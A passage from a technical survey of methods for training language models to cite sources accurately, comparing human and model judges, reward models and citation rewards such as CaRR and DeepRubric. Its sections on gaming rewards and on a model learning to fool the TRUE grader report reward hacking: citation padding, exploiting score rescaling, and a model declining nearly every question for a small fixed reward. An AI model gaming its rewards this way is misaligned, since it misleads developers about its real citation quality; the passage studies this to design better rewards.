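Here $q_k$ is the fraction of the answer's citations that point to source $k$. An answer that cites four sources once each has a count of 4 and a diversity of 2. If it cites each of them twice, the count doubles but the diversity stays at 2. If all its citations go to one source, the diversity is 0.

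The table shows the results for SciArena. Each figure is the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead over the other answer on that feature grows by one standard deviation. "Unique content" is the share of an answer's content that the other answer lacks. A dagger marks effects that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Who judged | Diversity | Count | Length | Unique content |
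|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2† | +4.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +5.2 | +1.4† | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | −0.4† | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0† | +9.2 |

The researchers preferred answers that drew on more sources but had fewer citations overall. The effect of source diversity is small and barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.5 points. The effect of citation count is better established, with an interval from −5.3 to −1.7. On ResearchQA, both effects were in the same direction and larger, at +11.7 and −6.5 points, but much less certain because there were so few votes.

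When diversity stays fixed, a higher citation count mostly means citing the same sources again. This may annoy readers, but accurate citation sometimes requires it. If five statements in a row come from passage 3, each needs a citation to passage 3. A model trained on these votes could learn to drop some of the repeats, leaving statements uncited and lowering its citation recall. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the cited papers supported the statements, so we can't tell from their results whether the researchers who voted were penalising unnecessary citations or useful ones.

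### Judges that can't see the sources

The other four judges in the table are language models. They were asked to consider the "appropriate use of citations" but were given only the question and the two answers, whereas the researchers could look up the cited papers.

A judge that can't see the sources can assess citations only by how they look and what it remembers about the papers. All four models favoured source diversity about three to four times as strongly as the researchers did. Training on the models' votes could therefore reward a model for citing a new source in every sentence, whether or not the source supported the sentence.

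The judges also differed greatly. The three general-purpose models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers. Skywork, a model trained specifically to compare answers, had no preference for length but penalised citation count by 12.8 points. Labelling the same answers with Gemma or with Skywork would therefore train models towards quite different citation habits.

In ResearchQA, answers end with a list of references, and the citation numbers in the text don't always match it. People penalised mismatches by 10.1 points, while none of the four model judges showed a reliable effect. Hou and colleagues then altered only the reference list of one answer in each pair. When they inserted wrong publication years or scrambled the words in the titles, support for the altered answer fell by 6 to 20 points. When they swapped the web addresses among the references, it fell by only 2 to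 4 points, and the drop was reliable for just two of the judges. But swapped addresses are worse for a reader who wants to check a claim, because every link may lead to the wrong paper.

The judges therefore detect some damage to references. But none of these tests replaced a supporting source with a real one that didn't support the statement, and citing such a source is the error that matters most for training.

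### Why the public votes differently

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,650 votes from the general public on answers by models that search the web. In their data, answers with more citations tended to win, and irrelevant citations seemed to help almost as much as supporting ones.

Miroyan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both analysed their votes with the assumption about preferences that DPO starts from, plus one term:

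$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(b_A - b_B + \gamma z).$$

Here $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the overall strengths of the models that wrote the answers, $z$ is the normalised difference between the answers on some feature, such as citation count, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature. If two models are equally strong and $\gamma$ is 0.209, a $z$ of 1 raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

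| Feature | Search Arena, general public | SciArena, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 |
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |

For SciArena, the irrelevant citations include those that contradict the statement they are cited for. In Search Arena, contradicting citations had no clear effect. Language models classified which citations were supporting in about 800 Search Arena conversations and 3,000 SciArena votes, so these rows are less certain than the others.

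The most obvious explanation for the difference is expertise, since a specialist is more likely to notice that a paper doesn't belong in an answer. SciArena also shows each paper's author and year in the text, so a specialist may recognise the paper without opening it. Miroyan and colleagues found that the irrelevant citations in their data were often on a related topic or attached to a claim slightly different from the one in the source. A casual reader could easily miss either fault.

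Access to the sources can't explain the difference by itself, because users of Search Arena could click on the citations too. People also have to read the sources, and most probably don't. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate how much they trusted its answers. They randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations, some of which were random links taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with random citations less than those with real ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. People checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%, and they tended to trust those answers less.

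Because Ding and colleagues assigned the citations at random, their experiment shows that citations cause some of the extra trust. The arena studies show only correlations, and other differences between answers could produce them. In Search Arena, each system ran its own search, so an answer with more citations may have come from a more thorough search. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its comparisons when it retrieved a large amount of text and 57.6% when it retrieved less. In SciArena, both models worked from the same papers, so neither had the advantage of a more thorough search.

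Longer answers also tend to contain more citations, and people in both arenas favoured longer answers. The Search Arena estimate for citation count doesn't appear to adjust for length, whereas Hou and colleagues adjusted for length, content and diversity together. This difference in adjustment also explains how one analysis of SciArena votes could find a slightly positive estimate for citation count and another a negative one. In the first analysis, an extra citation may bring in a new source, which the voting researchers liked, whereas in the second it is mostly a repeat.

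On a rough common scale, more citations raised an answer's chance of winning by about five points in Search Arena and one point in SciArena. After the adjustments, they lowered it by 3.5 points in SciArena. The different voters and setting would then account for about half of the gap between the two studies, and the adjustments for the other half. The units don't match exactly, so this split is only a guide, but it suggests that neither explanation is enough alone.

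Users of Search Arena also favoured answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for news. These complaints are reasonable but unrelated to whether an article supports the sentence that cites it.

### Which sentences people want cited

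A model that cites has to decide when a sentence needs a source and which source to give. The scoring rules in the training literature differ on when a source is needed. ALCE expects a citation on every sentence, while LongBench-Cite accepts sentences without a citation if they don't need one.

Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, studied only the decision of when to cite. They took 6,000 sentences that Wikipedia's editors had tagged for some problem and grouped them into eight types:

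- sentences with missing information, such as an unnamed person or date
- sentences that reproduce an error from their source
- doubtful claims
- vague wording
- one-sided claims
- medical content
- jargon
- unclear text

They then paired sentences of different types and asked 402 people which of the two should have a citation. After removing fragments, they had 2,596 pairs, each judged by one person.

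People most wanted citations for medical sentences, which won between 57% and 76% of their comparisons with each of the other seven types. Differences among those seven are less certain because each pair of types has only about 93 judgments. With so few, a result between 40% and 60% could easily be chance, and nearly all the results among the seven fall in that range.

Ando and Harada gave the same choices to 11 language models. The models chose sentences tagged "citation needed" more often than people did, and sentences with numbers or personal names less often:

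| Kind of sentence | People chose it | Furthest model | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "citation needed" | 58.7% | Llama 70B, 74.8% | +27.4% |
| Contains a number | 61.9% | Mistral Small, 48.0% | −22.6% |
| Contains a personal name | 51.7% | Llama 70B, 41.3% | −20.1% |

These are the extreme cases. Compared with people, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, two stronger models from 2025, chose sentences with numbers almost exactly as often, but still chose "citation needed" sentences 17% to 20% more often. People chose sentences with names only 51.7% of the time, and 50% would mean no preference, so the result for names is weaker than it looks.

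Ando and Harada attribute the models' preference for "citation needed" sentences to the Wikipedia text in the training data, and treat it as a bias to correct. But experienced editors added those tags because they thought the sentences needed a source, so a model that picks them more often than paid volunteers do may be matching the editors' judgment. Whether that is an error depends on whose preferences the developer wants the model to follow.

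They then trained five models with DPO on 1,206 of the pairs and tested them on another 1,288. Llama 1B had the largest relative gain, 11.8%, which raised its agreement with people from 50%, the level of chance, to about 56%. Llama 3B and Mistral Large gained 9% to 10%, while Mistral Small and Llama 70B got slightly worse. The average gain was 5.8%. Before training, the best of the 11 models agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. Each pair had only one human judgment, so it is unclear how often two people would agree and how much higher a model could score.

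These experiments involved no sources, so they can't improve a model's choice of passage. Teaching a model when to cite also takes different labels from teaching it which passage to cite. When to cite is largely a matter of preference, and a hospital and a film website could reasonably want different answers. The choice of passage depends on facts that a vote can't change, such as whether passage 3 gives the wind speed. A developer can teach both with DPO, using pairs of answers that differ in whether a sentence has a citation to teach when to cite, and pairs that differ in which passage a sentence cites to teach the choice of passage.

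### How well reward models judge citations

Developers who can't afford human votes often use a reward model, which scores or compares answers in place of a person. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 reward models on 1,485 pairs of answers written from retrieved documents, where guessing would score 50%. Some of the pairs test citation, including whether a model detects missing or excessive citations.

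The best model scored 76.5% on the citation pairs. Skywork-Critic-70B, which had the highest score on the whole benchmark, scored 68.1%, and GPT-4o scored 64.4%. Citation scores averaged about ten points lower than general helpfulness scores. The judges' prompts included the retrieved documents, so supplying the sources isn't enough to make a weak judge reliable.

Models trained to answer from documents weren't better judges. Jin and colleagues tested several such models by checking which answer in each pair got the higher probability. The two versions of Self-RAG, the system that provided APO's critic, picked the better-cited answer only 57% to 58% of the time.

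The scores depend on how Jin and colleagues decided which answer was better. A panel of four commercial models rated each answer on clarity, accuracy and three aspects of its citations, and the answer with the higher average rating won. For citation pairs, the ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with a human annotator's judgments on a sample of 50. The same four models were also among the 45 judges, but when they compared the two answers directly, they matched the panel's verdict on only 58% to 64% of the citation pairs. A model can thus give quite different verdicts when it compares answers and when it rates each one on specific points, perhaps because the ratings came with detailed guidelines for judging citations.

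In SciArena, Zhao and colleagues asked models to predict researchers' choices in 2,000 pairs of answers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 65.1% of the time, well below the 82% agreement between experts. It was given only the answers and was predicting overall preference, so this result is weak evidence of how well it could check a citation against its source. Both benchmarks tested models that are now old, and current ones may do better.

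Hou and colleagues chose Skywork for their study because it led RAG-RewardBench, but it showed by far the strongest preference against citations. A judge's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to what a model trained on its preferences will learn. The benchmark counts excessive citation as an error, so a judge that prefers fewer citations could rank some pairs correctly without using the sources.

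### Collecting better labels

Labellers need to see the sources on the page where they work, since few people open links. An annotation page can show each statement beside the passage it cites, and a model judge can receive the same text in its prompt. Hou and colleagues recommend giving both people and models such tools, as well as written rules for judging citations.

Support needs its own label, separate from overall preference, as in the ratings for GopherCite. A developer can then build citation pairs from the support labels and use overall preference only to choose between answers whose citations are equally good. In the bridge example, the fuller answer would lose until someone corrected its citation. Labeling support separately adds work, because checking support is slow, as HAGRID found.

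Citation count and answer length also need controlling. It is enough if, across the whole dataset, the chosen answer has more citations than the rejected one about as often as it has fewer, and is longer about as often as it is shorter. Matching the number of citations in every pair, as in SelfCite's length balancing, would be a mistake if the model also has to learn not to cite too much, because a pair that teaches this must have more citations in the rejected answer.

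A developer with enough labels can run a regression like the one Hou and colleagues used to see how strongly each feature predicts the winner. With fewer labels, a simpler test is to count how often the longer answer won and how often the answer with more citations won. If either figure is far from half, the model can learn to use length or citation count as a shortcut without learning anything about what the passages say.

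## Citation rewards for models that search

Most of the methods for making preference pairs start from a question and a fixed list of passages. Many newer models instead write their own queries and read the pages they find, sometimes searching many times before they answer. Two attempts at the same question can turn up different pages, so a citation in one attempt may have no counterpart in the other. Pairs also become outdated as training changes the model's queries, because they may correct citations to pages the model no longer finds.

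Several systems published in 2026 therefore replace the fixed set of pairs with a score. The model runs new searches and writes new answers throughout training, and a program or another language model scores each answer for reinforcement learning. The citation reward is the part of this score that measures citation quality.

### Comparing answers within a group

Most of these systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts each question $G$ times, and GRPO compares the reward of each attempt, $R_i$, with the rewards of the whole group:

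$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage $A_i$ and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, while limiting how much one update can change these probabilities. Suppose two of eight attempts receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

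### Separate rewards for separate faults

Citation rewards predate these searching models. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind START, trained Llama-2-7B to answer from five supplied passages. The model earned 0.2 for each required fact in its answer, each statement that its cited passages supported, and each relevant citation, and lost 0.2 for each failure. TRUE judged the citations for the reward and also graded the final results.

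The model received the precision reward at each citation's closing bracket, the recall reward at the end of each sentence, and the correctness reward at the end of the answer. A wrong citation in the third sentence therefore brought a penalty at its closing bracket, not just a slightly lower total reward for the whole answer.

Huang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate ChatGPT's answers to about 3,000 questions. They then tried reinforcement learning with PPO, an older method than GRPO that trains a second model to predict rewards. They also tried rejection sampling, which trains the model to imitate only the best answers. In the "separate" version of rejection sampling, a program scored unfinished answers after every sentence and kept the best eight of 16 continuations. In the "single total" version, it scored 16 finished answers.

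| Training | ASQA: facts | ASQA: F1 | ELI5: claims | ELI5: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating ChatGPT | 35.6 | 71.2 | 12.0 | 47.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, single total | 34.3 | 72.8 | 11.5 | 50.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, separate rewards | 36.0 | 74.3 | 11.6 | 51.2 |
| Rejection sampling, single total | 38.0 | 71.5 | 11.6 | 51.4 |
| Rejection sampling, separate rewards | 40.1 | 75.5 | 11.7 | 56.8 |
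| Both methods, separate rewards | 40.1 | 77.1 | 11.5 | 60.5 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 40.0 | 72.8 | 13.5 | 49.2 |

Using both methods raised citation F1 over imitation by 5.8 points on ASQA and 12.9 on ELI5. Citations hardly improved on QAMPARI, whose answers are lists. Placing the rewards separately mattered less than the paper's title implies. In reinforcement learning, it added 1.5 points on ASQA and 0.7 on ELI5. The advantage was larger in rejection sampling, but both versions added up the same three rewards, so the gain must have come from a better search, which discarded weak answers sentence by sentence.

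Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the citation rewards or the correctness reward, using rejection sampling to train a separate model for each dataset. On ASQA, removing the citation rewards lowered citation recall from 77.7 to 49.5 and raised the share of required facts in the answers only from 40.2% to 41.3%. Removing the correctness reward instead raised recall to 79.4 and lowered the share of facts to 39.8%. On these questions, the citation rewards greatly improved citation recall with little loss of content.

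### CaRR: questions with hidden steps

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), a citation reward for agents that search the web. CaRR needs synthetic questions that take several steps to solve and have a short, known answer. An agent rewarded only for the correct answer can skip steps or guess.

Suppose the question is in what year the engineer was born who designed a suspension bridge that fell in the wind four months after it opened. A language model splits the question into facts with blanks: bridge A fell four months after opening, engineer B designed bridge A, and engineer B was born in year C. After the agent answers, a judge model applies three tests to each fact:

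1. The answer must name whatever fills the blanks.
2. The text of the cited pages must support the completed fact.
3. A chain of supported facts must connect it to the final answer.

The score is the share of facts that pass all three. If no cited page says who designed the bridge, the fact about its collapse has no link to the birth year, so only one of the three facts passes. The full reward for an attempt is

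$$R = R_{\text{answer}} \times (0.7 + 0.3\,\hat{r}).$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{r}$ is the share of facts that passed, divided by the highest share in the group. A correct guess without citations earns 0.7. If one attempt establishes all three facts, it earns 1 when its answer is also correct, and a correct attempt that establishes only one of them earns 0.8.

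Zhang and colleagues trained 4- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, first to imitate 832 successful searches by a stronger model, then with rewards on 2,234 questions. On BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online, the 30-billion-parameter model answered 20.5% of questions correctly after imitation. Further training with a reward only for correct answers lowered this to 18.9%, while training with CaRR raised it to 24.8%. The smaller model scored 14.1% after imitation, 14.7% with the reward only for correct answers and 17.5% with CaRR.

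There is less evidence about citations. Zhang and colleagues took BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the larger model had solved and split each into 10.1 facts on average. The cited pages supported 6.2 of these facts after imitation. That number fell to 5.3 after answer-only training and rose to 6.6 with CaRR, so most of CaRR's advantage over answer-only training came from avoiding the decline.

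No ablation removes only the citation check, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from citations. On BrowseComp, the smaller model scored 16.5% without the requirement to name the hidden people and things, and 15.1% without the chain. It scored 13.3%, below the imitation stage, when wrong answers could also earn credit for supported facts. The judge also compares each fact with the combined text of all the cited pages, so an agent could attach every citation to the wrong sentence and still pass.

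### DeepRubric: criteria built from evidence

Research reports have no short correct answer, so developers score them against a list of criteria. A language model usually writes these criteria from the question, and they may require information that no available source covers. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the sources instead and needs only a collection of documents, here Wikipedia and scientific papers.

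A language model divides a topic into narrower and narrower questions, keeping only those that the documents can answer. The tree averages about 54 questions. The model then merges some of the narrowest questions into one research question with about seven criteria. Another model checked the examples, revising 91.5% and dropping 7.9%, which left 9,064.

The reward for a report is half criteria, with 0.2 for overall format, 0.2 for citations and 0.1 for searching enough. The citation part is

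$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar{F}_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{format}}.$$

$\bar{F}_1$ is the average citation F1 of the report's claims, as scored by a judge model. $R_{\text{format}}$ is higher if the citation numbers match real search results, the cited claims are more than fragments, and the citations are spread through the report and point to at least six sources. The F1 term makes up only 12% of the total reward, and a report whose citations are well formatted but don't support its claims can still earn 0.4 of the citation part.

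The table gives citation scores on ScholarQA-CS2, a set of scientific questions, and overall scores averaged across that benchmark and two others. DR Tulu is an earlier open model of the same size, trained with criteria that change during training.

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| DeepRubric, imitation only | 83.9 | 61.4 | 60.8 |
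| DeepRubric, 75 steps | 89.3 | 72.1 | 67.1 |
| DeepRubric, 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 | 68.3 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 | 68.2 |

Imitating 200 examples from GPT-5.1 produced most of the improvement in citations. Reinforcement learning then raised precision by 7.6 points and recall by 10.8. DeepRubric matched DR Tulu using 750 GPU hours instead of 9,700, at an estimated cost of $1,700 instead of at least $30,000.

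In their main ablations, Zhu and colleagues changed only the criteria. After 75 steps, the overall average was 67.1 with the tree-based criteria, 64.8 with criteria written from the question alone, and 63.3 with criteria written from search results. All three versions used the same citation reward, so the comparison supports the tree-based criteria but can't show how much the citation reward contributed.

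### AttriCite: recovering an author's citation

Published papers contain millions of citations that people chose. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used some of them as training data in *ATTRICITE*. They hid the citation in a passage from a computer science paper and trained Qwen3-4B to find the cited paper with a scholarly search engine. The model had five actions, including searching, reading and selecting a paper. It could select only papers that its searches had returned, so it could not invent references.

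The reward is 1 if the model selects the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise. GRPO compared eight attempts per passage. The full collection has 7,607 passages, but Choi and colleagues trained the main model on only 350, from papers published in 2024. They tested it on 299 passages from 2025 that cite papers absent from the 2024 data.

| System | Correct paper selected |
|---|---|
| First search result for a fixed query | 35.5% |
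| Qwen3-4B, untrained for this task | 49.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.7% |
| AttriCite | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% |

Training mainly improved the searches. The right paper appeared in the results for 68.1% of the passages, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model selected it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. For example, one passage contained the claim that a "single direction" inside a language model controls its refusals of harmful requests. The untrained model ended up searching for work on cognitive psychology, while AttriCite kept the passage's distinctive words in its searches and found the paper. Accuracy on biomedical passages rose from 42.9% to 54.1%, although the training data didn't cover biomedicine.

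The reward is based entirely on the citation, so there is no separate citation term to remove. Choi and colleagues tried adding a bonus of 0.1 when the right paper appeared in the search results. With 350 training passages, accuracy was 52.0% with the bonus and 59.8% without it. With 1,000 passages, the difference was within the noise. They did not compare GRPO with training the model to imitate successful searches, so a simpler method might have done as well.

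Matching the author's citation also differs from finding a paper that supports the passage. In a check of 100 examples, the cited paper directly supported the passage in 68. Most of the other passages cited the paper for background. In 15 cases another paper could plausibly have fit, but a model that finds an equally good source gets no reward. AttriCite's training therefore suits finding a known source better than checking a claim.

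### How models can game the reward

A reward for coverage alone invites a model to cite everything it found, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, call "citation hacking". Their method, AWA-RL, trains a searching model to say when it lacks the information to answer, and includes a citation reward with a penalty for redundancy. A judge model counts how many of the known supporting facts the cited documents contain. It also assigns a penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on the proportion of citations that are irrelevant or repeat others. The advantage of an attempt is

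$$A = 2\,\tilde{R} + 3\,\tilde{V} - \tilde{D},$$

where $R$ is the reward for answering or abstaining, $V$ is coverage and $D$ is the redundancy penalty. The tilde means that each score has its group's mean subtracted and is then divided by its group's standard deviation.

This last step can defeat the penalty. Suppose eight attempts give the same answer. Four padded attempts cite every document and cover all four supporting facts. Four careful attempts cite only useful documents but miss one fact. Before rescaling, the careful attempts score higher, with $3 \times 0.75 - 0 = 2.25$ against $3 \times 1 - 1 = 2$. After rescaling, both coverage and redundancy become +1 for the padded attempts and −1 for the careful ones. The padded attempts then have an advantage of $3 - 1 = +2$, and the careful ones −2. The gap would be the same if padding added only 1% more coverage. If all eight attempts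 pad equally, the penalty disappears.

AWA-RL reports results for correct answers and refusals, but no citation scores and no run without the penalty, so whether the penalty works is untested. The same experiments show how quickly a model can exploit a badly set reward. A model with no prior training in searching declined to answer 99.9% of the time when it got a fixed reward of just 0.05 for declining.

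Limiting the number of citations is a cruder defence. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write peer reviews and replies to them, with references. The reward falls if the review has more than 3.5 citations per source, lists the same source twice, or departs from a set number of references, typically two to five. It falls by a full point if even one reference was not in the model's search results.

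With training, the review model's combined score on these citation rules rose from −0.93 to 0.79, and its score on the check for invented references rose from −0.82 to 0.86. These main results don't isolate the effect of the ratio limit. The rules also test whether a cited paper turned up in a search, not whether it supports the sentence. The ratio limit can also penalize good citation. For example, a review that cites two sources for eight statements has a ratio of 4, even if every statement needs a citation.

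CaRR's judge reads at most 20 cited pages, to stop agents from citing large numbers of pages. The trained agent cited 4.3 pages on average, so it could add many unnecessary citations before reaching the cap. The published ablations don't test the cap's effect.

For images, a reward can directly measure how much a citation covers. In *MCite-RL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model draws a box around the part of a page that supports its answer. One reward is the area shared by the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. If the evidence fills 5% of the page, citing the whole page earns only 0.05. This reward requires training data with the correct boxes marked. Zhao and colleagues report that their full system increased the overlap by 26% on average over ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, though it could also crop the page in several steps.

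A model can also pad the answer itself. In DeepRubric's formula, a sentence that needs no citation gets a perfect F1. A report with two supported claims and two unsupported ones averages 0.5, but adding four sentences like "In summary, ..." would raise the average to 0.75. Huang and colleagues sum their rewards over the answer, so each extra supported sentence with one relevant citation earns 0.4, whether or not the question calls for it. Their rejection sampling allowed at most five sentences per answer on ASQA and ELI5, which limited the padding. The trained model's answers were longer than ChatGPT's on ASQA, at 51 tokens against 38, but slightly shorter on ELI5.

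Their precision reward also didn't eliminate unnecessary citations. In a sample of 30 answers from the final model, redundant citations made up 32% of the citation errors. Some occurred when no passage was relevant and the model answered from memory but still cited passages. The ablation removed the recall and precision rewards together, so it doesn't show how much the precision reward reduced unnecessary citations.

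### Choosing between pairs and rewards

None of these projects trained the same model both on citation pairs and with a citation reward. Huang and colleagues came closest by testing two ways to use the same rewards. Imitating the best samples beat reinforcement learning by 1.2 points of citation F1 on ASQA and 5.6 on ELI5. Llama-2-7B reached an F1 of 77.2 on ASQA with PA-RAG's preference pairs and 77.1 with Huang and colleagues' rewards. The two projects used different training data and test questions, so the similar scores show only that neither approach has an obvious advantage when the passages are fixed.

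Training on preference pairs usually takes less compute than training with a reward. A developer scores the pairs once, can inspect them before training, and can reuse them to test another loss. SelfCite's main results needed only 2,000 examples. With a reward, every attempt requires new searches and often several calls to a judge model. DeepRubric's training run involved 71,680 attempts, and CaRR's about 54,000 for each model. But the compute needed depends heavily on the task. AttriCite, which used short searches and automatic scoring, took only about 26 GPU-hours.

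Both approaches can become unstable. SelfCite lost nearly all its gain when the number of pairs rose to 8,000, and DeepRubric stopped improving and sometimes got worse after about one pass through its 9,000 examples. Small choices in reward design can also ruin a training run, as with AWA-RL's fixed reward for declining to answer and CaRR's credit for wrong answers. Newly generated answers keep the training data up to date, but they also let the model learn to exploit any fault in the score, including the biases of a model judge if one is used.

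The evidence that citation-specific training improves citations is stronger for preference pairs than for rewards. PA-RAG and SelfCite measured citation quality before and after training on pairs that differed only in their citations. The clearest evidence for rewards is Huang and colleagues' ablation, which used a 2023 model that did not search. Pairs are therefore the safer choice for a model that answers from supplied passages. For a model that searches, a developer can start with a small set of good examples, as CaRR and DeepRubric do, and then add a citation reward. One training run without the citation reward would show whether it helps enough to justify running the judge.

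## How far citation accuracy improves, and how sure the measurements are

Almost every method covered so far raised its model's citation scores. How much these gains matter depends on the model's starting score, what graded its answers and what other qualities the answers lost.

### The main results side by side

The table shows each model at three stages: prompted to cite before any citation training, after imitation training, and after training with preference pairs or rewards. Where a paper gives only recall and precision, F1 is calculated from them. On ASQA, correctness is the share of required facts that the answers include. A dash marks a missing figure.

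| Method | Base model | Training data | Test set | Citation F1 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO | Llama-2-13B | 6,330 examples, about 95,000 pairs | ASQA | 38.9 → 63.5 → 71.2 | 35.2 → 36.6 → 40.5 |
| START | Llama-2-13B | 5,000 synthetic questions | ASQA | 38.9 → 23.5 → 80.0 | 35.2 → 39.2 → 44.2 |
| A3 | Llama-2-13B | 13,225 examples, reused for pairs | ASQA | 12.6 → 79.7 → 82.4 | 26.9 → 31.5 → 31.7 |
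| Fine-grained rewards | Llama-2-7B | About 3,000 questions | ASQA, own test questions | 14.7 → 71.2 → 77.1 | 34.2 → 35.6 → 40.1 |
| PA-RAG | Llama-2-7B | 58,858 examples, 47,712 pairs | ASQA | 25.7 → 72.8 → 77.2 | – |
| CaLF | MistralOrca-7B | 4 examples, 1,000 questions | ASQA | 55.6 → 62.6 → 81.5 | 40.2 → 38.4 → 41.7 |
| Trust-Align | Llama-3-8B | About 19,000 pairs | ASQA, answered questions only | – → 81.0 → 88.3 | – |
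| SelfCite | Llama-3.1-8B | 44,600 examples, 2,000 documents for pairs | LongBench-Cite | – → 73.8 → 77.9 | – → 69.6 → 69.8 |
| DeepRubric | Qwen3-8B | 200 examples, 9,064 questions | ScholarQA-CS2 | 46.0 → 70.9 → 80.7 | – |

The last three rows can't be compared with the others. Trust-Align's score leaves out the questions its model declined to answer, GPT-4o graded SelfCite under different rules, and DeepRubric's model searched for its own sources.

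The starting scores are the least reliable numbers in the table. The APO and START results both use a baseline of 38.9 on ASQA for Llama-2-13B with a few examples in its prompt. Wang and colleagues (A3) list the same ASQA and ELI5 scores for the chat version of that model, so one of the labels is probably wrong. They list 12.6 for plain Llama-2-13B. When the APO team ran the chat version, it scored 55.8. START's gain on ASQA is therefore 67 points over the 12.6 baseline, 41 over 38.9, or 24 over 55.8.

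The change in score from the imitation stage to the finished model is more reliable, because the same team measured both scores in the same way. START and CaLF gained the most from the later training, but both used a very small imitation stage. In the other rows, the later training added about 3 to 10 points.

The improvement depends heavily on the base model. On ELI5, A3's preference stage added less than one point for Llama-2-13B, 10 for Llama-3.1-8B, 12 for Llama-2-7B and 27 for Mistral-7B. Developers can't assume that preference pairs that worked well on one model will work well on another.

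Four of the methods have results on the same base model, Llama-2-13B:

| Method | ASQA: facts | ASQA: F1 | ELI5: claims | ELI5: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples | 35.2 | 38.9 | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| APO | 40.5 | 71.2 | 13.5 | 25.2 |
| Fine-grained rewards | 38.7 | 74.1 | 9.8 | 54.5 |
| START | 44.2 | 80.0 | 9.6 | 65.6 |
| A3 | 31.7 | 82.4 | 8.9 | 42.1 |

The results for START and A3 are the most comparable. Both teams used the same search methods, gave the model five passages, sampled answers with the same settings and graded them with TRUE. Huang and colleagues, who developed START, copied APO's scores from its paper but reran the fine-grained rewards method with its official code. APO's scores benefit from its rule for filling in missing citations.

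No method is best overall. A3 has the highest F1 on ASQA but includes the fewest facts, and on ELI5 it scores more than 20 points below START. Small differences are also weak evidence that one method is better. With ASQA's 948 test questions, if the standard deviation of scores across answers is about 30 points, the average has a margin of error of about two points, which is nearly as large as the gap between A3 and START on ASQA.

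### When the same model selects and grades

START, A3 and PA-RAG used TRUE to select their training data, and the fine-grained method used it to compute citation rewards. The evaluations of all four methods also used TRUE. A model trained this way can improve its score by learning to produce citations that TRUE classifies as supported, even if its citations don't become more accurate.

Suppose a share $s$ of a model's statements have real support. TRUE accepts a share $a$ of these, and wrongly accepts a share $b$ of the rest. The measured citation recall is

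$$\text{score} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b.$$

With $s = 0.6$, $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.1$, the score is 0.46. If training raises $a$ to 0.9 and $b$ to 0.3 without improving support, so that $s$ stays at 0.6, the score rises 20 points to 0.66.

A rise in $a$ is fairly harmless, because it means the model is wording supported statements in ways that TRUE accepts. It has plenty of room to rise, since TRUE accepted only 38% of supported claims in Malaviya and colleagues' test. A rise in $b$ is worse, because it means the model is learning to write unsupported statements that TRUE wrongly accepts.

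START's human evaluation, in which two annotators found full support for 76.2% of its statements and 68.5% of ChatGPT's, offers a way to look for this. The 30 answers from each system included ten from each test set. For the four trained systems, the table compares the annotators' figures with TRUE's citation recall, averaged over the same three test sets:

| System | TRUE | People | Difference |
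|---|---|---|---|
| START | 66.2 | 76.2 | +10.0 |
| Fine-grained rewards | 52.0 | 58.4 | +6.4 |
| Self-RAG | 40.8 | 45.7 | +4.9 |
| Imitating Llama-3-70B | 39.2 | 54.6 | +15.4 |

Human ratings show no sign that START's TRUE score was seriously inflated. People scored START 10 points higher than TRUE did, a gap between those for Self-RAG and the imitation model, neither of which used TRUE as a reward. If START had mainly learned to fool TRUE, people should have scored it lower than TRUE did, or at least the gap should have been smaller than for the other models.

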